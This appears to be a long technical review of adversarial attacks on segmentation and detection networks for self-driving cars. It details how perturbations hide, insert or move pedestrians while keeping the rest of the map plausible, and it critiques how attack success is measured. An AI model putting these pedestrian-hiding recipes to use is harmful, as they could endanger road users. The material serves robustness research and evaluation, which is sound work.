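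The perturbation resembles the target map. It has mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the map has buildings and fences, and when the model is given only the perturbation as input, its output looks much like the target. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the attack exploits these networks' useful ability to recognise objects at low contrast, which lets faint patterns override the clearly visible scene.

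### A dynamic target: the same street without pedestrians

The second attack removes every pedestrian, so each training image needs its own target map. The steps are:

1. The attacker runs the model on the clean image and marks every pixel that it labels "person".
2. Each marked pixel takes the label of the nearest unmarked pixel. If the nearest road pixel is 3 pixels away and the nearest building pixel 5, the new label is "road".
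3. All the other pixels keep the label the model gave them.
4. The attacker trains one perturbation on all the images, as for the static target, but with a weighted loss.

```
L = ω · Σ(person pixels) L_i  +  (1 − ω) · Σ(other pixels) L_i
```

The sum is divided by the number of pixels, which does not affect the direction of the step. The weight ω is necessary because pedestrians cover so little of most images. If they fill 1% of an image, the other pixels outnumber theirs by 99 to 1, and an unweighted loss mostly rewards leaving the image alone. With ω = 0.99 the two groups have equal total weight in this example. Metzen and colleagues tried several values, with a budget of 10 and validation images:

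| ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden (%) | Other pixels preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 41 | 96 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 94 |
| 0.99 | 83 | 91 |
| 0.999 | 88 | 89 |
| 0.9999 | 92 | 86 |

The two aims conflict throughout the table. Metzen and colleagues chose a weight of 0.9999 for their other experiments, which makes one pedestrian pixel count as much as 9,999 pixels of anything else.

They also restricted the perturbation to a square of 512 by 512 pixels that repeats across the image. This halves the number of values the attack can adjust and makes the perturbation less likely to work only on the 1,700 training images. Smaller squares hid more pedestrian pixels in new images but preserved less of the rest of the segmentation.

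With these settings, the results by perturbation budget were:

| Budget (of 255) | Hidden, training images (%) | Preserved, training images (%) | Hidden, new images (%) | Preserved, new images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 95 | 34 | 94 |
| 5 | 93 | 84 | 81 | 85 |
| 10 | 100 | 87 | 92 | 86 |
| 20 | 100 | 89 | 93 | 87 |

A budget of 2 is too small to hide most pedestrians, even in the images used to train the attack. Doubling the budget from 10 to 20 barely helps because the remaining failures occur only on new images, where the perturbation has to work without a target made for the scene.

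A preservation rate of 86% still allows large side effects. If pedestrians fill 1% of a 1024 by 512 image, they cover about 5,200 pixels, of which the attack hides about 4,800. It also changes the predicted labels of about 73,000 other pixels, or about 15 for every pedestrian pixel it hides. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting maps look patchy and would probably make a person suspicious on closer inspection.

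The side effects come largely from using one perturbation for all images. When Metzen and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image, they achieved both aims almost perfectly. An attacker who can do this for every camera frame therefore faces much less of a trade-off.

The attack is trained to push each pedestrian pixel towards one particular label, but the hiding rate counts a pixel as hidden if it gets any label other than "person". A pedestrian on the road whose pixels all become "building" would count as fully hidden, even though the map would still show a solid object in the car's path.

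When Metzen and colleagues applied their Cityscapes perturbations to CamVid, another set of street images, the dynamic attack still hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the others. However, the static perturbation made for FCN-8s worked only as an untargeted attack on a different network, PSPNet. It reduced PSPNet's mIoU from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the output's mIoU with the target map was only 9.5%.

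### Removing pedestrians and cars from driving scenes

Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021), in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, use the static target only when the self-driving car is standing still. When the car is moving, they use the dynamic target, because its false maps are based on the model's real output and change with it from frame to frame.

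They tested the dynamic target on ICNet, a network that processed full-size Cityscapes images at 19 to 26 frames per second, depending on the graphics card. With a budget of 10 and a separate perturbation for each image, they removed the pedestrians from the segmentation of one scene and the cars from that of another. In both images the other classes stayed intact, and the nearest-label rule filled the gaps with believable surroundings. They report the average mIoU over the whole Cityscapes validation set under this attack, with and without defences, but not the share of pedestrian or car pixels that disappeared. The experiment therefore extends the attack to a faster network and a second class, but does not show how reliably it hides either class.

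Bär and colleagues also point out that an attacker would struggle to compute a new perturbation for every image from a camera running at 20 frames per second. They therefore tried a universal attack called Fast Feature Fool, which does not even need training images. It searches for a pattern that makes every layer of the network respond as strongly as possible:

```
L(δ) = −log Π(layers ℓ) ‖f_ℓ(δ)‖
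```

Here f_ℓ(δ) is the response of layer ℓ when the network receives only the perturbation, and the attacker lowers L within the usual budget. The loss contains no labels, so the attack is untargeted. In the four scenes that Bär and colleagues show, it still removed the pedestrians and cars, along with much of the correct map. This would satisfy an attacker who only wanted to hide them, but not one who also needed to preserve the rest of the map.

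Bär and colleagues suggest that an attacker could reach the digital image through systems that let vehicles share sensor data with each other.

### Hiding, inserting and moving people

Another way to avoid slow computation for each frame is to train a second network to produce the perturbations. Chen, Wang and Crandall built such a generator in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models* (2022). It takes a camera image and outputs a perturbation with a budget of 10 in a single pass, so the attack can adapt to the scene without running PGD each time.

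Chen and colleagues train the generator by comparing the attacked model's output with a target map. They use three kinds of target, all involving the classes "person" and "rider":

- To hide people in their surroundings, they replace each pixel's label with the model's second choice. If the model gives a pixel 0.80 for "person", 0.15 for "sidewalk" and 0.05 for "wall", the new label is "sidewalk".
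- To insert a person, they take the outline of a person from another source, place it on the map and label every pixel inside it "person".
- To displace a person, they combine the two, removing the real person and inserting a false one elsewhere.

The generator has a second branch, which is trained to produce a correct label map of the clean image. Chen and colleagues reason that a network has to understand a scene to manipulate it well, so training it on ordinary segmentation should help it find better perturbations. The loss for this branch has a weight of 0.01.

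They attacked FCN-8s networks on three sets of street images. In each cell, the first number is the share of attacked pixels that the generator changed as intended, and the second is the share of other pixels that kept their label (both in per cent):

| Goal | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | 74.71 / 91.40 | 66.56 / 97.09 | 68.39 / 96.41 |
| Insert | 91.27 / 92.76 | 68.69 / 92.46 | 78.67 / 88.62 |
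| Displace | 67.73 / 88.74 | 66.54 / 90.58 | 56.07 / 85.42 |

Inserting people worked better than hiding them on all three datasets, although the difference on BDD100K was only about two points. Chen and colleagues suspect that insertion is easier because the false label does not have to fit its surroundings. For the same reason, they expect insertion to make the rest of the map harder to preserve. Insertion did preserve less of it than hiding on BDD100K and Mapillary, but slightly more on Cityscapes. Displacement had the lowest rate of intended changes on every dataset, as expected, since it requires two changes at once.

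On Cityscapes, Chen and colleagues' generator hid 74.71% of the target pixels and preserved 91.40% of the rest, compared with 92% and 86% for Metzen and colleagues' universal perturbation. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues also hid riders and used a different rule to choose the new labels. In their example, some "person" pixels remained where the people had been. A few leftover pixels barely affect the percentage but could still reveal that someone is there.

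### Why a plausible map may be harder to notice

An untargeted attack often produces a label map that could not depict a real street. Suppose road covers 40% of the map in one frame and none in the next. A person watching the output would notice, as would a simple program that compares consecutive frames, and either could then treat the camera as faulty.

If road covers 40% of an image and an attacker relabels a pedestrian who covers 1% as road, the share of road rises to 41%. Normal driving causes larger changes. The altered segmentation map also contains only objects that belong in the scene. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, some of the hidden people are labelled as part of the cars around them, which are common enough on a street to attract no attention. An observer would have to compare the map with the camera image or another sensor's data to recognise the error.

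This advantage depends on how well the attack preserves the rest of the map. Metzen and colleagues' universal perturbation removed the pedestrians but left patchy maps that could reveal the attack. The maps in Bär and colleagues' examples were cleaner, but each image required a separate perturbation. Both groups judged plausibility by eye and did not test whether safety drivers or monitoring software would notice the change.

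## How is success against semantic segmentation measured?

The success rate of an untargeted attack on an image classifier is the share of images that end up with a wrong label. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) calls this the fooling rate and notes that its meaning is unclear for segmentation. A single wrong pixel cannot count as a success, because label maps of clean images also contain errors.

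Researchers usually report how far the model's accuracy falls. Guo and colleagues list the drop in pixel accuracy as a common measure, and Agnihotri and colleagues used mean intersection over union (mIoU) to compare CosPGD with other attacks.

### What pixel accuracy and mIoU measure

Adversarial pixel accuracy is the share of pixels in the attacked images that the model still labels correctly. Adversarial mIoU is the model's mIoU on those images. Both suit an untargeted attacker who wants the model to mislabel as many pixels as possible, and both reach 0% when it mislabels every pixel.

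Pixel accuracy and mIoU can differ widely when a prediction is partly correct, because only mIoU gives every class the same weight. Suppose road covers 40% of an image, buildings cover 20%, and the other 17 Cityscapes classes share the rest. If an attack leaves the road and building pixels correct but relabels half of the other pixels as road and half as building, pixel accuracy is still 60%. The IoU is 40/60 = 0.67 for road, 20/40 = 0.5 for buildings and 0 for every other class, so the mIoU is only about 6%.

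Neither score shows which wrong labels the pixels received. An untargeted attacker does not need to know this, but a targeted attacker cannot tell whether the attack worked without it.

### A correct map without its pedestrians

Suppose a model labels every pixel of a street scene correctly. The scene contains all 19 classes, and pedestrians cover 1% of it and road 40%. An attacker then makes the model label every pedestrian pixel as road and changes nothing else:

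```
pixel accuracy:         99/100            = 99%
IoU of "person":        0/1               = 0
IoU of "road":          40/(40 + 1)       = 0.976
IoU of other classes:   1 each, 17 classes
mIoU:                   (17 + 0.976 + 0)/19 = 94.6%
```

The attack removed every pedestrian from the map, so it succeeded completely. But someone who saw only the 99% or the 94.6% would probably conclude that the model had withstood the attack.

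An attack that leaves every pedestrian correctly labeled can lower the mIoU further. If trucks, buses and trains each cover 0.3% of the image and the model labels all of them as buildings, pixel accuracy is 99.1%, but the mIoU falls to 84.0% because three classes have an IoU of 0.

A score computed over a whole dataset barely changes when an attack hides the pedestrians in only one image. If the attack works on one of 500 images with pedestrians, the IoU for "person" is 499/500 and the mIoU is 99.99%.

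Reporting the IoU for "person" separately helps, since this IoU falls to 0 in the attacked scene. However, it also falls when a model labels people where there are none. If an attack adds false pedestrians over another 9% of the image while the model still labels all the real ones correctly, the IoU for "person" is 1/10.

### Three measures for a targeted attack

An evaluator can judge a targeted attack by comparing the model's label map for the attacked image with the target map, the one the attacker wanted. Let A be the set of pixels whose label the attacker wants to change, |A| their number and N the number of pixels in the image. The model gives pixel i the label p(i) on the clean image and p'(i) on the attacked one, and the target map gives it t(i).

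```
target success rate:   Σ i∈A  1[ p'(i) = t(i) ]  /  |A|

preservation rate:     Σ i∉A  1[ p'(i) = p(i) ]  /  (N − |A|)

target agreement:      Σ all i  1[ p'(i) = t(i) ]  /  N
```

Metzen and colleagues used target agreement for their static target. For attacks that hide pedestrians, they reported preservation and a looser version of target success that accepts any label other than "person". None of the three measures requires a hand-labeled segmentation map of the attacked scene, which the attacker would not have.

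The table applies the measures to the street scene. The attack aims to relabel the pedestrians as road and keep all other labels unchanged. All values are percentages.

| Output | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Target success | Preservation | Target agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged map | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Pedestrians become road | 99 | 94.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
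| Pedestrians become building | 99 | 94.5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Whole image becomes road | 40 | 2.1 | 100 | 100 | 40.4 | 41 |
| Trucks, buses and trains become building | 99.1 | 84.0 | 0 | 0 | 99.1 | 98.1 |

Target success and preservation need to be measured together. An attack that gets the whole image labelled as road can score as high on target success as one that achieves the intended result, and an attack that does nothing scores perfectly on preservation.

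Target agreement covers both parts of the goal, but when few pixels are attacked, they have little effect on the score. If they make up a share a of the image, target agreement equals a × target success + (1 − a) × preservation. With a = 1%, doing nothing scores 99%, while an attack that relabels every pedestrian pixel as intended and preserves 86% of the other pixels scores 86.1%.

The mIoU between the output and the target map has the same problem as target agreement. IoU does not depend on which of the two maps is treated as correct, so the unchanged output scores 94.6% against the target map. Evaluators of a hiding attack therefore need to report at least target success and preservation together.

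An attack with a static target aims to match the target map at every pixel, so the natural measure is target agreement, the percentage of pixels that match, compared with the agreement before the attack. If the clean outputs already match the target map at half of all pixels, 91% agreement after the attack is a gain of 41 of the 50 percentage points available. Metzen and colleagues' static perturbation produced 78% agreement on CamVid, which is hard to judge without that baseline.

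All three measures count pixels rather than pedestrians. If a pedestrian near the camera covers 10,000 pixels and five distant ones cover 200 each, hiding only the nearest gives a target success rate of 91%, even though the other five remain in the segmentation map. Hiding only the five distant pedestrians gives 9%. An evaluator could also report the share of pedestrians who lose at least, say, 90% of their pixels, which would be 1/6 in the first case and 5/6 in the second.

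### One name for several success rates

Papers on segmentation use "attack success rate" (ASR) for quantities that have little in common. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, define it as a loss of accuracy:

```
ASR = mIoU on clean images − mIoU on attacked images
```

This ASR is the absolute drop in mIoU in percentage points, not a share of attempts or a relative fall. In the scene where all the pedestrians become road, the ASR is 100 − 94.6 = 5.4%. The relative fall is the same here because the clean mIoU was 100%. Turning the trucks, buses and trains into buildings hides no pedestrians but gives an ASR of 16.0%, about three times as high.

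The definition suits SegTrans, an untargeted transfer attack. Song and colleagues argue that attacks often fail to transfer between segmentation models because these models use context to correct errors. For example, a model recognises a motorcycle more easily when a person is riding it.

To disrupt this context, SegTrans divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a random rectangle in each and blacks out the rest. At every step, it sums the gradients from five such masked versions.

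On Cityscapes, with a budget of 8/255, SegTrans perturbations computed on an FCN gave an ASR of 60.59% against DeepLabV3+, compared with 44.36% for PGD and 53.87% for EBAD, an earlier attack that combines several substitute models. ASR here is the drop in mIoU from the clean score of 64.12%, so SegTrans left DeepLabV3+ with an mIoU of 3.53% and PGD left it with 19.76%. SegTrans also changed the images more than PGD within the same budget.

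Because the ASR cannot exceed the clean mIoU, it can rank attacks misleadingly when the target models differ. Two results on PASCAL VOC show the problem (all values in per cent):

| Attacked network | Clean mIoU | mIoU after attack | ASR | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN with MobileNet, attacked directly | 52.98 | 0.60 | 52.38 | 98.9 |
| PSPNet with ResNet-101, attacked through an FCN | 77.97 | 13.90 | 64.07 | 82.2 |

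The attack on PSPNet has the higher ASR, even though it leaves that network with far more of its accuracy. Dividing by the clean mIoU reverses the order. These ASR values come from a table whose caption describes them as adversarial mIoU, but they match the success rates that Song and colleagues report elsewhere. If they were adversarial mIoU, the attack on the FCN would have had almost no effect.

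Other papers count pixels or whole images. *ConSeg* (2025), which studies a backdoor planted during training, defines attack success rate as the share of pixels that the attack successfully manipulates. The pedestrian-to-road attack would score 100% by that definition if only the pedestrian pixels counted.

*SwitchPatch* (2025) presents a physical patch that takes effect only in a chosen context. For segmentation, its authors count a success only if three conditions hold:

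- The IoU within the attacked region changes by at least 0.5 in the chosen context.
- The predicted labels match the attacker's preset goals with and without that context.
- The model behaves normally when the context is absent.

This measure is closer to what a targeted attacker wants, since it requires particular labels. But a change of 0.5 can leave part of the object in the map, and a test restricted to the attacked region does not measure damage elsewhere.

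An average over classes can also hide large differences. In *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), another study of training-time backdoors, the attack succeeded at a rate of 0.94 when it relabelled cars as road but only 0.01 when it relabelled trains. The mean of those two rates is about 0.48.

### Averaging over images instead of classes

The way an evaluator averages mIoU affects how much small objects count. The usual method pools the pixels of all images. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, compare this with an average of the scores for individual images:

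```
class-wise:   CmIoU = (1/C) Σc [ Σn TP(c,n) / Σn ( TP(c,n) + FP(c,n) + FN(c,n) ) ]

image-wise:   NmIoU = (1/(N·C)) Σn Σc [ TP(c,n) / ( TP(c,n) + FP(c,n) + FN(c,n) ) ]
```

Here N is the number of images and C is the number of classes. TP(c,n) is the number of pixels in image n that the model correctly assigns to class c, FP(c,n) is the number it wrongly assigns to c, and FN(c,n) is the number of pixels of c that it misses.

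For example, one image might show a pedestrian covering 10,000 pixels, and nine others might each show a distant pedestrian covering 100 pixels. If an attack removes the nine distant pedestrians and leaves the near one, the class-wise IoU for "person" is 10,000/10,900 ≈ 92%. The image-wise average is 1/10 = 10%.

Halmosi and colleagues used both averages to re-examine 22 adversarially trained models. They ran ten untargeted attacks on each image, all with a budget of 8/255, and kept the most successful result. They chose this result separately for pixel accuracy and for mIoU, so the two scores can come from different perturbations of the same image.

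The table shows some of the results before and after the attack, in per cent. DDC-AT is a defence that trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. SegPGD-AT-100 and SEA-AT train only on attacked images.

| Model and dataset | Pixel accuracy | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PSPNet, Cityscapes | 93.09 → 0.00 | 66.28 → 0.00 | 52.57 → 0.00 |
| PSPNet with DDC-AT, Cityscapes | 92.80 → 0.01 | 63.90 → 0.01 | 50.97 → 0.01 |
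| PSPNet with SegPGD-AT-100, Cityscapes | 83.32 → 69.84 | 31.19 → 20.29 | 32.41 → 22.67 |
| PSPNet with SegPGD-AT-100, PASCAL VOC | 79.12 → 46.15 | 23.27 → 5.88 | 36.10 → 13.31 |
| UPerNet with SEA-AT (small), PASCAL VOC | 93.10 → 70.57 | 73.53 → 32.66 | 75.11 → 12.89 |

The UPerNet with SEA-AT looks fairly robust by pixel accuracy, and much better than the PSPNet in the row above it, but their image-wise mIoU under attack is almost equal. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that SEA-AT protects large objects and sacrifices small ones. In their example images, the attack removes small birds from the segmentation completely but leaves much of a large one.

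Pixel accuracy looks good here partly because 74% of the pixels in the PASCAL VOC validation images are background. A model that labelled every pixel as background would score 74%, more than the UPerNet does under attack. Excluding background pixels lowers accuracy under attack from 70.57% to 55.50% for the UPerNet and from 46.15% to 9.06% for the PSPNet.

The evidence for a bias against small objects is weaker for driving. Halmosi and colleagues did not test a SEA-AT model on Cityscapes, and the Cityscapes models that kept some accuracy score slightly higher image-wise than class-wise. But pixel accuracy is misleading on street scenes, since a model that still classifies 69.84% of pixels correctly has an mIoU of only about 20%.

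Stray pixels can also lower the image-wise score. The formula gives 0/0 for a class absent from both maps, so the evaluator has to decide how to treat it. If the evaluator skips such classes, one false "train" pixel in an otherwise perfect map of five classes adds a sixth class with an IoU of 0 and lowers the image's score to about 83%. A low image-wise mIoU therefore does not prove that small objects have disappeared.

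Image-wise mIoU does not show whether a targeted attack succeeded either. In the scene where every pedestrian is classified as road, it is the same 94.6%, because the scene contains all 19 classes. In a scene with only eight classes, it would be about 87%, but a reader still could not tell from that score that every pedestrian is missing.

### Why one attack is not enough

A model's apparent robustness can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. A PSPNet defended with DDC-AT had an mIoU of 23.04% on PASCAL VOC after ten steps of CosPGD, but 0.00% against the ten attacks that Halmosi and colleagues combined. The two evaluations prepared the images differently, which affected the clean scores, but that is unlikely to explain a fall to zero.

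The ten attacks include four that together form the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), two versions of DAG with different step sizes, and two new attacks called PAdam-CE and PAdam-Cos. The new attacks replace PGD's fixed-size steps with Adam, an optimiser commonly used to train models, and run for 200 iterations. PAdam-CE raises the cross-entropy loss, while PAdam-Cos makes the model's raw scores as dissimilar as possible from the correct labels.

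The figures below give the image-wise mIoU (in per cent) of DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes after each attack. SEA-JSD is one of the four SEA attacks, and PGD-AT-100 is a defence that trains only on images attacked with PGD.

| Attack | Ordinary | DDC-AT | PGD-AT-100 | SegPGD-AT-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.18 | 49.63 | 33.37 | 32.68 |
| DAG, smaller step | 5.48 | 45.29 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| PAdam-Cos | 0.00 | 0.64 | 22.58 | 25.40 |
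| SEA-JSD | 0.67 | 0.74 | 17.15 | 25.14 |
| PAdam-CE | 1.39 | 1.09 | 20.66 | 23.11 |
| Best of all ten, per image | 0.00 | 0.02 | 15.86 | 21.82 |

An evaluator who used only DAG would conclude that DDC-AT had nearly solved the problem. PAdam-Cos is the strongest single attack on the first two models, SEA-JSD on the third and PAdam-CE on the fourth.

The most effective attack also varies between images. Against an ordinary PSPNet on Cityscapes, SEA-JSD caused the lowest mIoU on 46.6% of the images and PAdam-Cos on 38.8%. Against the SegPGD-AT-100 version, PAdam-CE was most effective on 66.6% of them.

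The same caution should apply to targeted attacks, which Halmosi and colleagues did not test. If one attack fails to remove the pedestrians from a label map, another might succeed. Combining several attacks would also require a rule for choosing between them, because one might hide more pedestrian pixels while another preserves more of the rest of the map.

### What the largest benchmarks test

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) introduces two benchmarks for comparing models under the same conditions. SemSegBench covers 76 trained segmentation models and DetecBench covers 61 object detectors, with 6,139 evaluations in total. Both test models against adversarial attacks and ordinary image corruptions such as fog, blur and noise.

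Their main score for attacks is the Reliability Measure, the model's worst result under a set of 20-step attacks. For segmentation, it is the lowest mIoU under PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. For detection, it is the lowest mAP under PGD and BIM, a version of PGD that starts from the clean image instead of a random point.

All these attacks are untargeted, so the benchmarks measure how much accuracy a model can lose, but not how easily an attacker could remove pedestrians from its output or insert a false car. The developers say they intend to add targeted attacks to SemSegBench. For DetecBench, they plan to explore attacks designed for detectors, which they left out so that the same methods would work on every architecture.

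When each pixel value could change by up to 8/255, almost all the segmentation models failed completely, so their scores could not be used to rank them. The evaluation therefore also used an L2 budget, which limits the overall size of the perturbation. With that budget, models with a higher mIoU on clean images also tended to do better under attack.

Even with identical settings, a model can score higher simply because the attack suits it poorly. The standard implementation of Mask2Former, a transformer-based network, does not provide a separate loss for each pixel, so the developers could not run SegPGD or CosPGD on it. It looked slightly more robust than other models after 20 steps of PGD, but with 40 steps and a budget of 2/255 on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes, its mIoU fell to 0.35%, compared with 3.8% for a version of SegFormer. The developers conclude that Mask2Former is merely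 harder to attack.

They rely on mIoU alone because it correlates strongly with pixel accuracy and average per-class accuracy on clean images, under CosPGD and under image corruptions. The choice among these measures may therefore matter little when ranking models under untargeted attacks. None of the three measures targeted success, however, since all stay above 94% when every pedestrian in the example scene becomes road.

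The developers justify using overall mAP for detectors on the grounds that it correlates with the separate scores for small, medium and large objects. They show this for clean images, fog and low light but not for adversarial attacks, so an attack could affect small objects much more than one would infer from overall mAP.

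## Are targeted attacks harder than untargeted ones?

Targeted attacks are expected to be harder, because every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. On the same model and images, with the same perturbation budget, the best possible untargeted attack therefore succeeds at least as often as the best possible targeted one. If an attacker can hide the pedestrian in 90 of 100 images within that budget, the attacker can cause an error in at least those 90.

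This argument does not show how large the gap is, and it applies only to the best possible attacks. Researchers run particular attacks for a limited number of steps, and sometimes the targeted attack does more damage because the untargeted one is weaker than it could be. This happened with Yahn and colleagues' hiding attack on AlignDETR.

The argument also holds only if any error counts as untargeted success. If the untargeted attacker has to ruin the whole output, a targeted attack can be easier. In a Cityscapes image where pedestrians cover 1% of the pixels, hiding them requires changing about 21,000 labels, compared with about two million to ruin the whole segmentation map. A small budget might be enough to hide the pedestrians but not to ruin the map.

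### Full access and the whole image to change

In *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021) ran targeted and untargeted attacks on one network for fisheye cameras. A shared encoder extracts features from the image, and separate decoders use them for segmentation, object detection, distance and motion. The researchers attacked one task at a time on 100 test images.

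The untargeted attacks pushed the output as far as possible from the original. The targeted segmentation attack was meant to relabel vehicle pixels as "void" in half of the images and road pixels as "void" in the other half. The detection attacks were directed only at the object confidence, which the targeted version raised or lowered at random to add false objects or remove real ones.

With white-box access, they used gradients for 50 steps. With black-box access, they made 25 slightly noisy copies of the image at each step, ran the network on each, and averaged the copies, giving more weight to those that served the goal better. The table shows how much of its clean score the attacked task lost, in per cent:

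| Task attacked | Access | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (mIoU) | White-box | 86.8 | 32.0 |
| Segmentation (mIoU) | Black-box | 26.1 | 16.1 |
| Detection (mAP) | White-box | 39.8 | 71.9 |
| Detection (mAP) | Black-box | 39.4 | 34.4 |

Even a targeted attack that worked perfectly would leave most of the mIoU intact, so the segmentation results may not confirm that targeted attacks are harder, although they seem to. The network has seven segmentation classes. Suppose "void" is one of them, all seven start with the same IoU, and an attack reduces the IoU of the erased class and of "void" to zero. The mIoU then falls by 2/7, or 29%. A fall of 32.0% could therefore mean that the attack erased nearly everything it aimed at, or that it erased less and damaged other classes.

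For detection with white-box access, the targeted attack instead did almost twice as much damage as the untargeted one. Sobh and colleagues fixed the step size and the number of steps but reported no common perturbation budget, so the two attacks may have changed the images by different amounts. They also tuned their settings on only three images. Neither result measures how often the attacker caused the chosen error.

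The attacks also damaged tasks they were not aimed at. The targeted white-box attack on segmentation reduced the detection mAP by 21.3%, and a targeted attack that made near pixels seem far away reduced the segmentation mIoU by 40%, more than the targeted attack on segmentation did. Causing one wrong output while keeping all other results correct is therefore harder on a multi-task network than on one that only does segmentation.

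Sobh and colleagues also tested slight blurring as a defence. Blurring clean images lowered the segmentation mIoU by 4.4%. Blurred images from the targeted white-box attack scored 5.5% below the clean score, and those from the untargeted attack scored 14.2% below it. Blurring therefore removed almost all the damage from the targeted attack, which suggests that errors chosen by the attacker are easier to undo. This evidence is weak, because the targeted attack did less damage before blurring.

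### Hiding people with a very small budget

In *UniNet*, Gurulingan, Arani and Zonooz (2021) come closer to measuring success at the chosen goal. They attacked another multi-task network, also called UniNet, on Cityscapes. Their targeted attack used Metzen and colleagues' nearest-label rule to hide people. With a budget of only 2/255, it reduced the IoU for "person" from 77.75% to 10.39%. The same attack on MTI-Net++, which has a different architecture, reduced it from 79.09% to 10.33%.

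With the same budget, untargeted PGD on UniNet's segmentation loss reduced mIoU from about 74% to 26.83%. This left 36% of the original average over all classes, while the hiding attack left 13% of the original score for its chosen class. An attacker can therefore remove most of a chosen class with a budget at which the untargeted attack leaves over a third of the overall score. This comparison does not show that hiding a class is easier than causing any error, because PGD took only three steps at this budget and the average includes large surfaces such as road.

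The hiding attack on UniNet's segmentation also lowered the detector's score for people from 35.23% to 8.95%. This side effect helps the attacker, because a pedestrian who is missing from the label map is not fully hidden if the detector still draws a box around them. The attack sometimes failed. In one failure that Gurulingan and colleagues show, some "person" pixels remained and the detector still found the person.

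Targeting a specific wrong class can have the unwanted side effect of changing the box's shape. Gurulingan and colleagues adapted DAG to make UniNet's detector swap "person" and "car". Their loss covered only the classes, but the boxes often changed shape too. People labelled as cars tended to get wide or square boxes, as real cars do.

Some measures count a mislabelling attack as successful only if the new box overlaps the old one enough, so an attack that changes the box's shape can fail even when the detector reports the chosen class. Suppose a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high becomes 200 wide and 100 high around the same centre. The two boxes share 10,000 pixels and together cover 30,000, so their IoU is 0.33 and the attack fails at a threshold of 0.5.

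### One attack scored by both tests

The most direct way to compare the difficulty of targeted and untargeted attacks is to score the same attacked images twice, once for any wrong class and once for the chosen class. Chow and colleagues did this for the mislabelling version of TOG, the attack family whose running time and distortion barely depend on the goal. An attack counts as a success in either score only if the bounding box stays in place.

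The gap between untargeted and targeted success rates depended on the target class. It was about 20 percentage points or more when the target was the least likely class. When the target was the most likely wrong class, most mislabelled objects got that class, and only a small share got another wrong class.

Requiring a specific label may therefore reduce an attacker's chance of success only slightly if a stop sign must be read as a similar sign, but more if it must be read as an umbrella. However, Chow and colleagues optimised these perturbations for the chosen class. A perturbation optimised for any wrong class might need a smaller budget, and a test with one fixed budget cannot show whether it does.

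### Why a targeted attack can leave more pixels wrong

Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, compared the two kinds of attack using the same perturbation budgets and numbers of steps. They used FGSM and its iterative version, which works much like PGD. The targeted attacks pushed each pixel toward the class to which the model gave the lowest probability. For both kinds, they measured the share of pixels with any wrong label.

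The results below are for DeepLabV3+ on PASCAL VOC, where 2.92% of pixels were wrong without an attack (all values in per cent):

| Budget (of 255) | Steps | Wrong pixels, untargeted | Wrong pixels, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 17.81 | 19.68 |
| 8 | 1 | 17.93 | 19.66 |
| 16 | 1 | 16.67 | 17.65 |
| 4 | 5 | 56.73 | 64.30 |
| 8 | 10 | 74.94 | 82.51 |
| 16 | 20 | 80.98 | 91.68 |

The targeted attack produced more wrong pixels in every row, and Maag and Fischer report the same pattern on Cityscapes.

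The loss offers a likely explanation. Pixels that are already wrong dominate plain untargeted PGD. In a targeted attack, a pixel's influence on the next step is 1 minus the probability of the chosen class, so it shrinks once the pixel has reached its target. Here are two example pixels, one still correct and one that already has the chosen label:

| | Correct pixel | Pixel with the chosen label |
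|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the chosen class | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Influence in the untargeted attack | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Influence in the targeted attack | 0.99 | 0.05 |

The targeted loss concentrates on pixels that the model does not yet assign to their target class. SegPGD and CosPGD reweight the untargeted loss to get a similar focus. Maag and Fischer did not test either attack, so the targeted attack's advantage in their table may reflect the weakness of a plain untargeted loss.

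The choice of target probably contributes too. The least likely class is almost never correct, so a pixel changed to that class is nearly always misclassified. The iterative untargeted attack, however, tended to produce maps with large regions of only a few classes, and some pixels in these regions can still be labeled correctly by chance.

The share of wrong pixels also does not show how many pixels the model classified as the attacker's target class. With 91.68% of the pixels wrong, the target success rate could be almost as high or far lower.

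Other targeted attacks score much lower on this measure because of their targets. On Cityscapes, a static attack that used the label map of another street as its target caused around 50% of pixels to be misclassified. Maag and Fischer think this may be because road and sky often occupy the same pixels in both scenes.

A dynamic attack that removed pedestrians from the segmentation left only about 15% of pixels mislabeled, compared with 6.84% for DeepLabV3+ without an attack. The increase of about eight percentage points is still larger than the share of the image that pedestrians usually cover, so the attack probably changed many labels that it was meant to preserve.

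### Which attacks software can recognise

Targeted attacks may be harder to conceal than untargeted ones. Maag and Fischer tested this with software that uses only the segmentation model's output probabilities. One of its main inputs is entropy, which is higher the more evenly the model spreads probability over the classes at a pixel. The software averages entropy, two similar measures and the probability of each class over the image, then uses these averages to classify the image as clean or attacked.

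The detector recognised targeted FGSM attacks better than untargeted ones, with accuracies above 80% for every segmentation model. The untargeted iterative attack did great damage but was harder to detect, because the segmentation model was often confident about the large regions it got wrong. The targeted iterative attack produced a patchwork of many classes with high entropy. Maag and Fischer suggest that the unlikely target classes caused this, so an attack with a more plausible target might be harder to detect.

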